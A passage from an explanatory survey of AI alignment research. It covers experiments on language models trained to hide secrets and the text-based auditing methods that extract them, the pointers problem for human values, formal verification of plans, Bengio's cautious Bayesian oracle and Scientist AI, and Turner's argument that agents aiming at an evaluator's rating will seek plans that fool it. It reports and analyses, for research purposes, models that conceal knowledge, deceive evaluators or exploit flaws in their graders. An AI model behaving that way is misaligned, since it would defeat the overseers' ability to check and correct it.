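As in the SmartVault, people can confirm only the simple cases. But learning from disagreements works only if failed tampering resembles successful tampering. The Alignment Research Center lists nine features that make the worst case hard, and one is that undetectable tampering may have nothing in common with tampering that a person could recognise.

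### Experiments on facts that language models withhold

Later experiments mostly used language models that contain a fact but don't output it. The models in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) had learned to make systematic errors in certain contexts, such as when the name "Bob" appeared. *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (2026) summarises the finding that probes of these models' middle layers often picked up knowledge that didn't depend on the model's final answer.

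Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a fact while denying they knew it. One hints at a secret word, such as "gold", but never says it. Another follows an instruction hidden in a simple code. A third gives advice that suits the user's gender but denies knowing it. A smaller model, the auditor, then had to guess the secret.

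Information from the models' internal states helped the auditor, but methods that used only text worked better. The best methods were writing the opening words of the model's reply, such as "My secret is", and letting the model continue, or having the model write the user's next message. With direct questions, these methods succeeded over 90% of the time for the coded instruction and the user's gender, but were much less effective for the secret word. The internal methods did worse partly because a model can refuse a direct question without activating the secret.

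An earlier draft had reported much better results for reading the secret word from the model's internal states. Training on such narrow data had biased the model's activations towards the secret, which made it unrealistically easy to read. The researchers corrected this by adding at least ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training data.

Planted secrets may therefore be easier to find than what a model learns in ordinary training. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, studied behaviour that nobody had planted. In one case, a model misstated the range of a function's output in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the function's parameters "max" and "min" were renamed "a" and "b". Another model had to predict whether edits like this would change the behaviour. Three tools for reading internal states, all of which had helped to uncover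 planted behaviour, did not improve its predictions. The tools usually picked up both the edited feature and the behaviour, but almost never the link between them. A causal link is probably harder to read than a fact such as where a diamond is, so this result is only indirect evidence against a reporter.

Probes also have trouble with cases unlike their training data. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), lie detectors scored 0.99 out of 1 on the kinds of lie they were trained on, but for two of the four models, performance dropped on a kind left out of training. A probe would show this pattern if it had learned to detect something that accompanies the familiar lies instead of lying itself, just as a human simulator does well on every case that people can label.

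Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, accept that a model may learn to please its evaluator, so they describe that evaluator in the prompt. Their model judged whether a user's answer to a one-digit sum was right. In training, each prompt stated how readily the evaluator would reward agreement with a wrong answer. In the test, the prompt described a strict kind of evaluator not used in training. The model approved 21.6% of wrong answers, compared with 47.9% after training without these descriptions. However, the model learned to respond to the description in only six of the nine training runs.

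People can check one-digit sums, so the description only had to bring out a concept that the model shared with its trainers. A reporter in the SmartVault would have to connect "an evaluator who is never fooled" to facts that people can't check and that the predictor may represent in an unfamiliar way.

The secret-keeping tests avoid most of that difficulty too. The researchers knew each secret and could state it in a few words, and a model that learns from human text probably represents "gold" much as we do. In the worst case, though, the predictor's model is far larger than any human's, and a single human concept may depend on a large part of it. The tests are harder in one respect, because the researchers trained their models to hide the answer, while the SmartVault's predictor has no such training and needs only a reporter that can translate it.

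## Human values as the goal: finding them inside the world model

The SmartVault's designers could name what they wanted to protect. Getting an agent to serve human values in general is harder, because those values refer to things as people picture them, and the agent may picture the world differently. John Wentworth calls this *The Pointers Problem* in a 2020 essay.

His opening example is an AI that learns what someone wants by asking them to rank snapshots of possible worlds. In one world, a genocide is taking place in a distant country. The person doesn't notice it in the snapshots, so they rank that world about the same as one without a genocide. If a snapshot includes a news report of mass graves, they rank that world low. The AI may conclude that people mainly object to genocides that are reported in the news.

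Suppose a genocide lowers a world's value by 100, and a person who sees nothing wrong still thinks there is a 1% chance of a hidden one. They rate a world with no genocide and a world with a hidden one both at −1, and a world with graves in the news at −100. An evaluator that learns these ratings has the same fault as the human simulator, but in judging whole worlds. It gives a plan 99 points for suppressing the news, the same as for preventing the killing.

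### What values take as input

Wentworth models the person as an ideal reasoner with a causal model of the world. The person chooses the action *a* with the highest value of

> E[*u*(*X*) | *a*]

where *X* stands for all the variables in the person's model, *u* is their utility function and E is the average over what they think might happen. Most of these variables are latent. Eyes register light, and the person infers trees, cars and other people from it. The person wants others to be happy, not just to look happy, so *u* takes the latent variables themselves as input. But the person can only ever calculate an estimate of *u*.

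An AI that tries to maximise *u* on the person's behalf faces three difficulties:

- **The variable may match nothing in the AI's model, or in the world.** Someone may care about the happiness of ghosts.
- **The person may never have estimated it.** If *u* adds up everyone's happiness and a choice affects only a neighbour, the person can compare the options by the neighbour's happiness alone. They can therefore care about strangers they have never thought of, and their choices need not reveal how much.
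- **The data may not settle it.** Someone may hope that a friend who vanished ten years ago has had a happy life, and never find out. Even a perfect reasoner might be unable to tell from everything that person has seen.

Asking people to rank the AI's actions instead of snapshots doesn't avoid these difficulties. People would have to predict everything an action leads to, and the action might not fit into their model of the world at all, as genetic engineering would not have fitted into a premodern thinker's. Wentworth points out that an AI that plans with the human model inherits its bad predictions, but if the AI plans with a better model, the variables that people care about may not be defined in it.

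A capable language model presumably has a variable for what people mean by "happy". But as Wentworth points out in the discussion under his essay, the designers must know which variable it is, or have some other way to make the training signal depend on it. An AI that learns to get people to press an approval button may understand a request for a fusion generator perfectly and still supply a design with side effects that nobody will notice until they have pressed the button.

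### When the thing people value does not exist

Wentworth took the name from earlier posts by Abram Demski, who then wrote a follow-up, *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021). Demski distinguishes the mismatch between models from several related problems, such as people's inability to evaluate a whole world and the fact that many different goals can fit the same behaviour.

His main example is depression. Many psychologists think it is only a set of symptoms that reinforce one another, though people talk about it as one hidden condition that causes them. Suppose people could understand only this simpler model, and an AI tracked every symptom and link but had no variable for depression. The AI should be able to use its detailed knowledge to help. But if it aims to make people believe depression is cured, it will deceive them, and if it uses their simpler model instead of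 its own, it will give them poor treatment.

One solution is to translate between the models as faithfully as possible. Demski doubts that this is quite right, because there may be no good translation, in which case the AI should fail gracefully rather than act on the least bad one. De Blanc's corridor program had this weakness, since it returned a map no matter how poorly the two models matched.

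Demski would instead use people's own beliefs as the standard. The AI's estimate of depression should be one that people expect to track the truth, even where it disagrees with their own estimates. In the same way, a patient who doesn't understand a psychiatrist's Nobel-winning theory of depression might still trust the psychiatrist's judgment of how depressed they are over their own. The AI must not aim to match people's own estimates, because it could do that by fooling them.

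The standard depends on how good people's reasons for trust are. The psychiatrist has a record of treatments that work, but a human simulator would also have an excellent record on the cases people can check. Demski adds that people can inspect the AI's design for signs that it is trying to fool them, which helps if they understand the design well enough.

If ghosts don't exist, nobody has to make them happy, so it isn't obvious why they are a problem. Demski therefore imagines a society in which people justify honesty, hard work and not murdering their relatives by the need to keep their ancestors' ghosts happy. If they learned that ghosts don't exist, they might keep these values and drop the explanation. They might instead drop every value they had justified by ghosts and keep only things like physical pleasure, beauty and dancing. Or they might try to work out which values they would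 have held anyway.

An AI with a good model of these people could predict how they would respond. But they might not trust their own first reaction, just as people in shock might not trust a decision they make that day. Demski concludes that they need help to think it through, and that the AI should look for the response they would endorse if they were wiser. A reader objects that most of a person's motives, such as protecting their family, would remain if they stopped believing in ghosts. The objection is probably right about ghosts in most societies, but it is less reassuring if many of the things people value turn out, like depression, not to be single things.

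In a comment under Wentworth's essay, Demski also argues that the AI should take on people's beliefs along with their values. If an AI is convinced that the moon is made of blue cheese, its plans will look reckless to anyone who isn't, even if it has exactly their utility function. He means the starting beliefs that people would endorse on reflection, not their mistakes. Those beliefs could include trust in machine learning where that trust is warranted.

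### A utility function over the model's own states

*Finding Goals in the World Model* (2022), written by three researchers in a training programme under Wentworth, proposes to define the goal in the AI's vocabulary from the start. The AI serves one person, the operator:

1. Developers train a world model only to predict observations. It represents each moment by a latent state.
2. A program searches the world model for the operator and estimates the operator's policy, which is the rule that determines what they would do in each situation.
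3. Another program infers which utility functions would explain that policy. Each one takes a sequence of the world model's latent states and returns a number.
4. A hand-written search looks for actions whose predicted consequences score well.

The inferred function is already expressed in the world model's terms, so nobody has to translate "happy" into them. The inference should improve as the world model learns more about the operator.

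The inference gives each candidate utility function *U* a weight:

> weight of *U* ∝ 2ᵍ · 2⁻ᴷ

*K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes *U*, so simple goals start with more weight. *g* measures how good the operator is at achieving *U*. It is −log₂ of the probability that a random policy would do at least as well. If one in eight random policies would do at least as well, *g* is 3.

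For example, suppose the operator makes tea every morning and occasionally spills it. The numbers here are invented:

| Candidate goal | *K* | Random policies that do as well | *g* | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drink tea | 20 | 1 in 2³⁰ | 30 | 2¹⁰ |
| Drink tea, but spill it on certain days | 35 | 1 in 2³⁵ | 35 | 1 |
| Avoid tea | 21 | nearly all | 0 | 2⁻²¹ |
| No preference | 2 | all | 0 | 2⁻² |

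The formula favours the plain goal over the one with spills by 1,024 to 1, even though the goal with spills fits the behaviour better. It therefore counts the spills as clumsiness, and the researchers hope to handle human irrationality in general the same way.

The "avoid tea" row matters because Stuart Armstrong showed that a preference for simple explanations can't separate a person's goals from their mistakes. Someone who is good at getting tea behaves just like someone who wants to avoid tea and is terrible at it, and the two explanations are about equally simple. When a reader raised this objection to the proposal, one of the researchers replied that the formula also favours competent agents. In the table, favouring competence rules out the reversed goal. But if people reliably fail at something, the formula may count the failure as what they wanted.

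A goal loses weight unless each extra bit in its description makes the operator's success twice as rare. Concern for strangers takes many bits to describe, and a person who never meets them has little chance to show skill at helping them. The proposed method would also use what the world model predicts the operator would do in hypothetical situations, and what it has learned from psychology and moral philosophy. This could make up for the missing evidence if those predictions are good.

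The operator's mistaken beliefs are harder to deal with. The formula measures success by either the AI's view of which worlds are likely or a general prior over worlds. The researchers weren't sure which to use, but neither is the operator's own view. If the operator takes an umbrella on a day that the AI knows will be dry, carrying umbrellas starts to look like a goal. Similarly, someone who lights incense for ghosts would seem to like incense. Demski's argument for learning beliefs along with values applies here.

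### Finding the right person in a network

The researchers built only a toy version, with very short lists of possible goals, policies and environments. In a real system, the hardest step would be locating the operator. They say it is unclear, even in principle, how to list all the computations in a neural network's world model. The formula also requires replacing the operator's policy in the model with random policies.

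The proposal is either to use the model's high-level concepts, if theories such as natural latents can identify them, or to design the network so that it has to represent agents in a recognisable form. Vanessa Kosoy's more formal theory, which inspired the proposal, has a mathematical way to determine which programs are running in a hypothetical universe, but nobody has a practical version for a neural network.

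A reader asked why a tool that could find the operator inside the network couldn't also read off their preferences. The reply was that the formula tests how well a computation achieves goals, whatever form the computation takes. It could therefore recognise a person even if the model represents them in a form no human would think of. This is an advantage only once someone has a list of computations to test.

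The search could also find the wrong agent, such as a chess program, which is better at its goal than any person is at theirs and has a much simpler goal. Evolution and even a thermometer might also score well, and the world model might contain powerful imaginary agents with harmful goals. The researchers would need a very reliable classifier to exclude all of these. Kosoy's version narrows the search to agents that helped bring the AI into existence.

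Even with the right person, the bias toward short descriptions may distort the result, because length is measured in the world model's vocabulary, which may be unlike ours. If the operator's happiness takes 500 bits to describe and a smile takes 50, the smile scores higher unless the operator's behaviour favours happiness by more than 450 bits. Defining the goal over the model's own states removes the need for a dictionary, but human concepts may still be complex to describe in those states.

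It is also uncertain whether people have a utility function to find. The researchers think that people probably come close enough to maximising one, but accept that the best-fitting function might be highest for an outcome the operator would hate. They treat this as an empirical question. *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* (2024) gives a related test, based on the reward signals in a person's brain instead of their behaviour. By this test, a person has real values to the extent that assuming a consistent set of values makes those signals easier to predict. If the assumption doesn't help, sceptics are right that there are no values to find.

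A comment under the proposal points out another danger, which comes from how the agent handles its own uncertainty. Suppose it thinks there is a 60% chance that people would like to spend the rest of their lives in a blissful coma, worth 100 if they would and −100 if they wouldn't. Leaving them alone is worth 0. These are the scores, in a slightly simplified version of the example:

| Plan | If the answer can change the goal | If the agent keeps its current average |
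|---|---|---|
| Impose the coma | 20 | 20 |
| Leave people alone | 0 | 0 |
| Ask, then do as they say | 60 | 12 |

An agent that treats its current average over the possible goals as the goal itself values the coma at 20 no matter how people answer. Asking would only add a 40% chance of missing out, so the agent doesn't ask. A sound design has to keep the possible goals separate and use later evidence to decide between them.

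### How the researchers changed their minds

The proposal ends with each of its three authors giving their current view. One used to think that inner misalignment, where a learned part of the system ends up with its own goal, was not a core problem for this kind of design, but now considers it the main one. The world model has to represent people, so it can represent agents, and one of those agents could gain influence over the system. The shortcuts that speed up the search could also develop goals.

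Another no longer expected advanced AI to have separate parts. He thought the core of its intelligence would probably be a search procedure learned inside one large network, leaving no clean place to insert the inferred utility function. The third still thought separate parts might make alignment easier, but by less than he had hoped, and he wanted more experiments. He had also become more worried about the choice of priors. These changes of mind count against the plan as a whole more than against the inference formula, which could in principle be used with other designs.

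### Reading the whole world model

The comment about the coma suggests making the goal a pointer to a concept inside the world model, so that the goal changes as the model learns. A more ambitious version is that reading and editing the world model would be enough to align an AI, even if developers couldn't understand its plans and motives. They could find the concept they want and train the AI to pursue it. They could also keep only the world model, then train a new agent or write a search program on top of it.

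Human values may be too muddled to form one concept, so the goal could instead be the process by which people work out their values, or what a person means by an instruction. Supporters of this approach expect world models to be easier to read than motives. They reason that every other part of the AI has to use the world model, so its contents should stay in a consistent format, and someone who deciphers that format could then read the whole model.

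Experiments with ROME, a method for editing facts in language models, are evidence against a unified world model. After an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, a language model talks about the tower as if it were there, but doesn't mention it when asked about Rome. Supporters of the idea reply that more capable systems may need a more unified world model, or that researchers haven't yet found the one in current systems.

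Another objection is that a world model may contain several concepts that roughly match a human one, and which ones it contains depends on how it was trained. Developers would still have to choose between them, and a planner could exploit the difference. Reading the model also wouldn't settle which of Demski's three reactions to choose in the case of ghosts, because the model would contain people's belief in ghosts but no ghosts.

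In *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), Wentworth still wants to look for a target among an AI's internal concepts and point the AI's search at it. He says this first requires understanding abstraction well enough for interpretability to work reliably. *Research Agenda: Synthesizing Standalone World-Models* (2025) instead proposes building a readable world model with no agent attached, by compressing large and varied data into the shortest possible description in a language people can read, such as Python. If the world has a natural hierarchy of parts and wholes, the shortest description should follow it.

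People would then study this model for knowledge that could help with alignment, such as better ways to interpret neural networks. They would not have to find human values in it first. The agenda gives an optimistic estimate of three to five years of work. Its theory of how to learn a concept from many examples is well developed, but its method for recognising a familiar thing in a new form is still informal, and its ideas for sorting raw data into suitable examples are only preliminary.

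## Proving that a plan meets a specification

If people could read an agent's world model, they could write the goal in the same language and have a program prove that a plan meets it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes making powerful AI systems safe in this way. A separate program, the verifier, must show that a plan is safe enough before it goes ahead, so nobody has to understand the AI that proposed it.

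### What each part has to deliver

The world model has to predict how each action would affect the world, in enough detail to cover everything that matters for safety. Where its builders are unsure, it should allow for too many possible futures rather than too few. If they don't know the odds of something, such as what a person in the room will do next, the model can list the possibilities without probabilities, and a plan has to be safe under each of them.

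The specification defines which effects are acceptable and how much risk is tolerable. Unlike the diamond maximiser's utility function, it must have an upper limit, so that a plan can satisfy it completely. Once a plan meets a requirement of 99%, the planner gains nothing by exceeding it.

The verifier takes a plan or policy, the world model and the specification, and must return a proof that the plan meets the specification, or at least a bound on the probability that it doesn't. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10 and place ordinary testing low because testers can miss serious faults. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before release, but users got round its safety measures within a day. Strong guarantees start at level 8, where the verifier can measure how much it has left unchecked.

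This makes the comparison exact, because the specification refers directly to states of the world model and the verifier has nothing to translate. The same was true of the heating controller, which compared only a single temperature.

### A small example of model checking

Probabilistic model checking is an established way to do this calculation. Suppose a robot arm has to put a glass on a shelf. Its world model has three states: the glass is at the start, on the shelf or broken. Each attempt puts the glass on the shelf with a probability of 0.90, returns it unharmed to the start with 0.08 and breaks it with 0.02. The requirement, in a logic for statements about probable futures, is

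> P≥0.99 [F shelf]

which means that the glass must eventually reach the shelf with a probability of at least 0.99. Let *p* be the true figure in the model. The arm either succeeds at once or returns to the start and has the same chance again, so

> *p* = 0.90 + 0.08*p*, which gives *p* = 0.90/0.92 ≈ 0.978

The plan fails the specification, and more attempts can't help because the calculation already allows for any number of them. If a gentler gripper breaks the glass with probability 0.005 and succeeds with probability 0.915, *p* is 0.915/0.92, or about 0.995, and the plan passes.

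Both proofs are sound, but they apply only to the model. If engineers enter 0.005 for an arm that really breaks the glass with probability 0.02, the verifier will correctly prove that the plan passes, but the arm will break four times as many glasses as the model predicts. The plan fails if the breakage probability is above 0.0092. To be 95% confident from testing alone that the arm's probability is below that, the engineers would need about 325 attempts in a row without a breakage.

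The engineers could also put their uncertainty into the model. If the model lists both figures without probabilities, the plan has to pass under the worse one, and it fails. If the model includes probabilities, the plan passes once the engineers are at least 72% sure of the lower figure, because the weighted average of 0.978 and 0.995 is then 0.99.

Small errors in the model also add up over a long plan. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the model has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong at each step, a plan that provably meets its specification in the model will meet it in the real world with probability at least (1 − *ε*)ⁿ over *n* steps. If *ε* is 0.1%, this minimum is about 90% after 100 steps but only 37% after 1,000.

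With any pass mark, some plans will pass because the model is wrong about them, and an exact verifier can't detect that. A planner that submits plans until one passes is more likely to end up with such a plan.

### Letting the most worried plausible theory decide

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) assumes that one of a set of world models is correct, but that nobody knows which. Following the majority of the models could mean rejecting the correct one. The highest estimate of harm from any model, however, is never lower than the true risk, because the correct model is in the set.

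That would let the least plausible member block everything, so the method first removes theories that the evidence has made unlikely:

1. Each theory starts with a prior probability. The data raise or lower it, which gives the theory's posterior probability.
2. The method ranks the theories by posterior. A theory stays if its posterior is at least a fraction *α* of the combined posterior of itself and every theory ranked above it.
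3. Each remaining theory estimates the probability that the action causes harm. If the highest estimate is over the limit, the system rejects the action.

The guarantee is that, with a probability of at least 1 − *δ*, the following holds at every step and for every action:

> true probability of harm ≤ highest estimate among the remaining theories

It requires *α* to be smaller than *δ* times the prior of the true theory. With probability at least 1 − *δ*, the true theory's posterior never falls below *δ* times its prior, so it stays above *α* and the theory is never removed.

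In the glass example, suppose that the arm's probability of breaking the glass on each attempt is 0.02 under one theory and 0.005 under the other, and that the theories start out equally likely. The acceptable risk of a breakage is 1% per task. For a 95% guarantee, *α* must be below 0.025. Each success is slight evidence for the safer theory, a breakage cancels out about 84 successes, and an attempt that returns the glass to the start favours neither theory. The method allows the plan after 222 successes without a breakage, when the posterior of the riskier theory falls below 0.025. A system that used the average of the two estimates would allow it after 58.

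The bound depends on three strong assumptions: the true theory is on the list with a prior above zero, the system calculates the posteriors correctly, and the data contain some information about harm. A long list can also make the method very cautious. If a million theories start out equally likely, *α* has to be below 0.00000005, and almost any theory that the data haven't refuted can be enough to block an action.

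Bengio and colleagues tested this in a simulated game of up to 25 moves. On each move, the agent picks one of ten actions and gets a random reward, but a reward that is too large causes an explosion that kills the agent. When *α* was close to 1, the method rarely rejected an action and the agent often died. When *α* was close to 0, the method rejected almost everything, so the agent survived but earned little. In between, the method did about as well as averaging. The game has 1,024 possible theories, so a 95% guarantee requires *α* to be below about 0.00005, which is probably in the range where the agent can hardly act.

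The limit for each action also has to be much stricter than the acceptable risk for the whole game. If every action had a 10% chance of causing an explosion, the agent would die in 93% of full-length games.

Theories can differ in what they count as harm as well as in what they predict, which gives a partial answer to the SmartVault problem. One theory might define harm by what happens to the diamond, and another by what the sensors record. As long as the sensors work, no data can distinguish the two. If *α* is small enough, the method keeps both and follows whichever predicts more harm. If the first theory counts tampering with the sensors as harm, the system can avoid the first act of tampering. If tampering happens anyway, the new data will favour the second theory, which is wrong.

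### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Estimating these probabilities for the real world would require a very capable AI, which might have goals of its own and misreport the risks. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes Scientist AI, a design meant to prevent this.

The predictor's training data treat "an engineer wrote that the bridge is safe" as an observation and "the bridge is safe" as a hypothesis whose probability the predictor has to estimate. This is meant to stop the predictor from simply imitating what people say. Training also never rewards the predictor for what happens after people receive its answers, so it has no direct incentive to influence them. Before the system releases an answer, a guardrail uses the predictor to estimate how much the release would raise the probability of a specified harm compared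 with giving no answer. If the increase is too large, the system withholds the answer.

The central result is a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor anyway:

> probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

To define *R*, the paper groups possible predictors by how well they do on the training objective. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training favours some over others, and *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were a thousand, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

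The inequality is simple, so the safety case depends on the arguments that *C* and *R* are small. *R* should be small because serious harm would require many false reassurances that fit together, which a predictor is very unlikely to produce by accident. *C* should be small because nothing in training directly rewards such a pattern. The argument about *C* is less certain, since training could favour dangerous predictors through some accidental correlation. The bound assumes this effect is limited.

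The guarantee is also based on the danger that an ideal reasoner would infer from the same data, so it doesn't cover hazards that the data show no sign of. Bengio and colleagues accept that they haven't fully solved the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. The predictor has to explain its estimates through statements in ordinary language, each with its own probability, but it might also hold beliefs that it can't put into words.

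### Objections and replies

Nobody has a formal definition of harm that covers everything an AI might do to people. As a starting point, Dalrymple and colleagues propose that an event causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some default, and a different event would have led to a better one. Whether a care robot causes harm by bringing a patient's medicine an hour late depends on whether the default is medicine on time or no medicine. Someone has to choose the default and rate the outcomes for each situation, and the proof won't cover anything they leave out.

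Their main reply is that many useful specifications don't need a general definition. Engineers can specify that a car as a whole must not hit a pedestrian, even though nobody can formally define what a pedestrian looks like to a camera. A DNA synthesiser could come with a proof that it can't make certain pathogens. They add that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal statement of what the AI should do, and that AI systems could help by finding cases where two draft specifications disagree. These replies are good for cars and laboratory machines, but they don't solve the problem for a general assistant that must never give harmful advice, because whether advice is harmful can depend on almost anything in the user's life.

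A second objection is that the world is too complicated for any model to support such a proof. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the model can include its own uncertainty, which makes the guarantee weaker but keeps it accurate. They also argue that an AI can be very dangerous only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which means that accurate models must be possible. But the accurate model might exist only inside the AI, in a form that nobody can read. That model could then have no variable that matches a specification written by people, as in the diamond problem.

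Their last reply is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage because regulators can then challenge those assumptions. The system can also compare its observations with the model as it runs and switch to a simple backup controller when they disagree, but the switch comes too late if the first mistake is irreversible.

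Formal proofs have also traditionally taken a great deal of expert work, and the number of states grows quickly. The glass example has three, but a machine with 100 on-off parts has about 10³⁰. Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to do most of this work. People wouldn't have to trust the AI that finds a proof, because a few hundred lines of code are enough to check one. Of their replies, this is the one that later evidence supports best. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line program that would have taken engineers an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. She expects proofs to take little human work, and people to spend their time on checking specifications and assumptions instead. In the glass example, they would have to check the 0.005.

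### What exists in 2026

The best practical examples of verification are in software. Ammann points to HACMS, a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA. The formally verified components it used, such as the small operating-system core seL4, withstood sustained attacks by security testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. Software suits this method because a program is already written in a formal language. Even so, attackers have broken into some verified systems through physical properties of the hardware, which shows that a sound proof can fail when its model leaves something out.

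Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), where Dalrymple worked when the 2024 paper appeared, runs a programme called Safeguarded AI to develop these ideas. The programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should only operate behind a verifying "gatekeeper". Ammann, who now directs the programme, wrote in May 2026 that timely international agreement on this had become less likely. The programme now focuses on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, and will end in late 2027.

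ARIA has also moved £18 million from training specialised AI models to building tools for writing and checking proofs. ARIA (2025) explained that it expected general AI models to gain many of the same abilities soon, so it would probably have found no team worth funding for the training work. Eight new projects, listed on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, share £22 million to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware is secure. They include work on containing AI agents and on protecting code on millions of Android devices.

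Scientist AI is at an earlier stage. Bengio is developing it at LawZero, a nonprofit he founded. The 2026 paper sets out requirements for converting the training data but no finished method. In February, the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) named this kind of work as a possible area of cooperation. Funding is now less of an obstacle, since LawZero (2026) announced up to C$300 million from the two countries in September.

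LawZero wants to use the predictor to monitor other companies' AI systems and block harmful actions. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) proposes experiments to test the assumptions behind the safety case. It also says the case doesn't cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or agents built on top of the predictor. LawZero is still researching how to build such agents safely.

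## Should an agent aim at its evaluator's verdict?

An evaluator has to be right about every plan an AI submits, including plans the AI chose because they would pass. In 2022 Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued against trying to build an evaluator this good. He thinks designers make an earlier mistake when they give an agent the goal of finding plans that an evaluator rates highly.

### An agent that wants high ratings

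Suppose designers build an evaluator that estimates how many diamonds a plan would produce, then train a planner to find the plans with the highest estimates. Turner rejects this design, which he calls grader-optimisation; the planner is the actor and the evaluator is the grader. If the training works perfectly, the agent aims for high estimates, and making diamonds is only one way to get them. If it finds a plan that gets a higher estimate by fooling the evaluator, it chooses that plan, and a wider search is more likely to find one.

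The argument is about what the finished agent aims at, so trainers can still grade a model's behaviour and use the grades to adjust it. The argument also applies when the evaluator is not a machine that the agent could tamper with. If the agent aimed for the plan that Albert Einstein would rate highest after long thought, a plan could still contain an argument that would mislead him. Turner does not object to judging plans. A person does nothing wrong by thinking of five ways to spend the day with his brother and picking the one that sounds most fun. The problem arises if his only aim in life is to carry out the plan he would rate as most fun.

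Turner illustrates this with a mother who wants her son to work hard and behave well at school. She could make him want exactly that, or want to do whatever she would rate as hard work and good behaviour. At first, both versions of the boy study. But the boy who wants high ratings learns that his mother unwittingly favours plans involving the gym teacher, on whom she has a crush, so he spends more time near the teacher. Once he is far cleverer, he finds that drawing certain scribbles on a blackboard, with his head tilted at 63 degrees, makes his model of her return a rating of 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9, while the boy who wants to work hard has no reason to draw them.

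Turner thinks the problem with aiming at a rating goes beyond its being an imperfect stand-in for diamonds. Two people obsessed with diamonds may have different goals, with one preferring pink and the other white. He expects that both would still make diamonds if they became superintelligent, while an agent that wants ratings would not. He expects the same failure with goals as simple as planting flowers. He is about 95% confident that nobody will train an evaluator that is secure against a planner of similar intelligence, and 90% confident even if the evaluator is somewhat smarter. He makes an exception for agents with few options, which would cover the planner that chose among 12 recorded motions.

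Even an honest reporter in the SmartVault would not be a safe target. Turner thinks an exhaustive search for plans that make the reporter report "the diamond is in the room" would find some that produce this report when the diamond isn't there.

### Why an agent would avoid fooling itself

Suppose an agent knows that its evaluator has a flaw, and has to choose how to spend the day. With made-up numbers:

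| Plan | Diamonds the agent expects | Rating the agent expects |
|---|---|---|
| Improve the diamond furnace | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Look for a plan that the evaluator overrates | 0 | 1,000,000 |

Even if two agents understand the evaluator equally well, the one that wants diamonds will improve the furnace, while the one that wants a high rating will look for a flaw in the evaluator. The same reasoning applies when the evaluator is the agent's own judgement. An agent that wants diamonds loses diamonds whenever it fools itself, so it has reason to avoid lines of thought likely to mislead it. To avoid them, it must be able to predict where a line of thought will lead and decide whether to pursue it.

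An agent that doesn't aim at its evaluator's verdict can still make mistakes. One reader imagined the boy who values hard work learning some popular neuroscience and asking a friend to operate on his brain to make him less distractible. Turner accepts that this could happen. He claims only that the boy isn't looking for such errors, so he should make fewer of them than an agent that is.

### Values that shape which plans come to mind

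For Turner, a value is anything that influences an agent's decisions in certain situations. He describes the boy's first day at school after his mother has given him the value of working hard:

1. His friends start talking about the video game Fortnite.
2. He predicts that he will still be thinking about the game during maths, and so will learn less.
3. This matters to his new value, so he looks for the cause and traces it to the conversation.
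4. He decides to get away from his friends, asks Steven about a maths problem and starts to walk off.

Most of this happens without conscious thought. The boy never compares every possible way to spend the morning. His values affect what he notices and what kind of plan he looks for. In the usual loop of predicting, scoring and choosing, by contrast, the evaluator only scores plans that a planner has already proposed.

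Turner also sketches a program for a diamond-making agent. It starts with a plan to do nothing, draws five possible changes from a learned model, and accepts the first one that it predicts will yield more diamonds. It repeats this until no suggested change helps. This program still scores plans, and Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, asked how it differed from the design Turner rejects. One possible difference is that the program would reject the suggestion "search for ways to fool the diamond count", as long as it correctly predicts that this would yield no diamonds.

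Turner argues that such values don't have to work in every situation. A love of sweets might consist of thousands of small rules, such as planning a trip to get some when hungry, and a person who lost one of these rules would still love sweets. He also imagines a man who is kind except in one holiday home, where he becomes abusive. If the man knows this, he can stay away from the house. But an agent that searches for plans its evaluator will rate highly will seek out the situations where the evaluator fails.

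This tolerance has limits. If someone replaced "sweets" with "flowers" throughout the rules, Turner says, the person would eat flowers when hungry.

### Whether agents can do without wide search

Paul Christiano took Turner to be saying that people should not build systems that search for high-scoring plans. He replied that this might be fine if planning turned out not to be useful, or if someone could persuade everyone to avoid it. Otherwise, researchers need a way to get the benefits of planning without its dangers. An agent might also learn to plan internally, even if nobody gave it a separate planner.

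Wei Dai, who also writes about alignment, added that an agent that searches less would lose to an equally well-equipped rival that searches more. Turner thinks the reverse, because an agent that considers every possible plan has to spend effort defending its evaluator against its own search, while people usually get by with considering two or three plans. He still wants agents to plan, but without treating the highest rating as the goal.

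Dai's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that people already work roughly the way Turner describes, yet they join cults and adopt destructive ideologies, some of which they think up themselves. An AI as capable as a whole society might have to search as much as that society does, and would come across dangerous ideas about as often. Turner replied that many of these ideas come from people who design them to persuade, but he accepted that Dai's examples made dangerous ideas seem more common than he had thought. Small searches can also go wrong. In one of Tian and colleagues' experiments, a robot planner began to replace working plans with overrated ones after only 11 rounds.

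### Instilling a value can fail too

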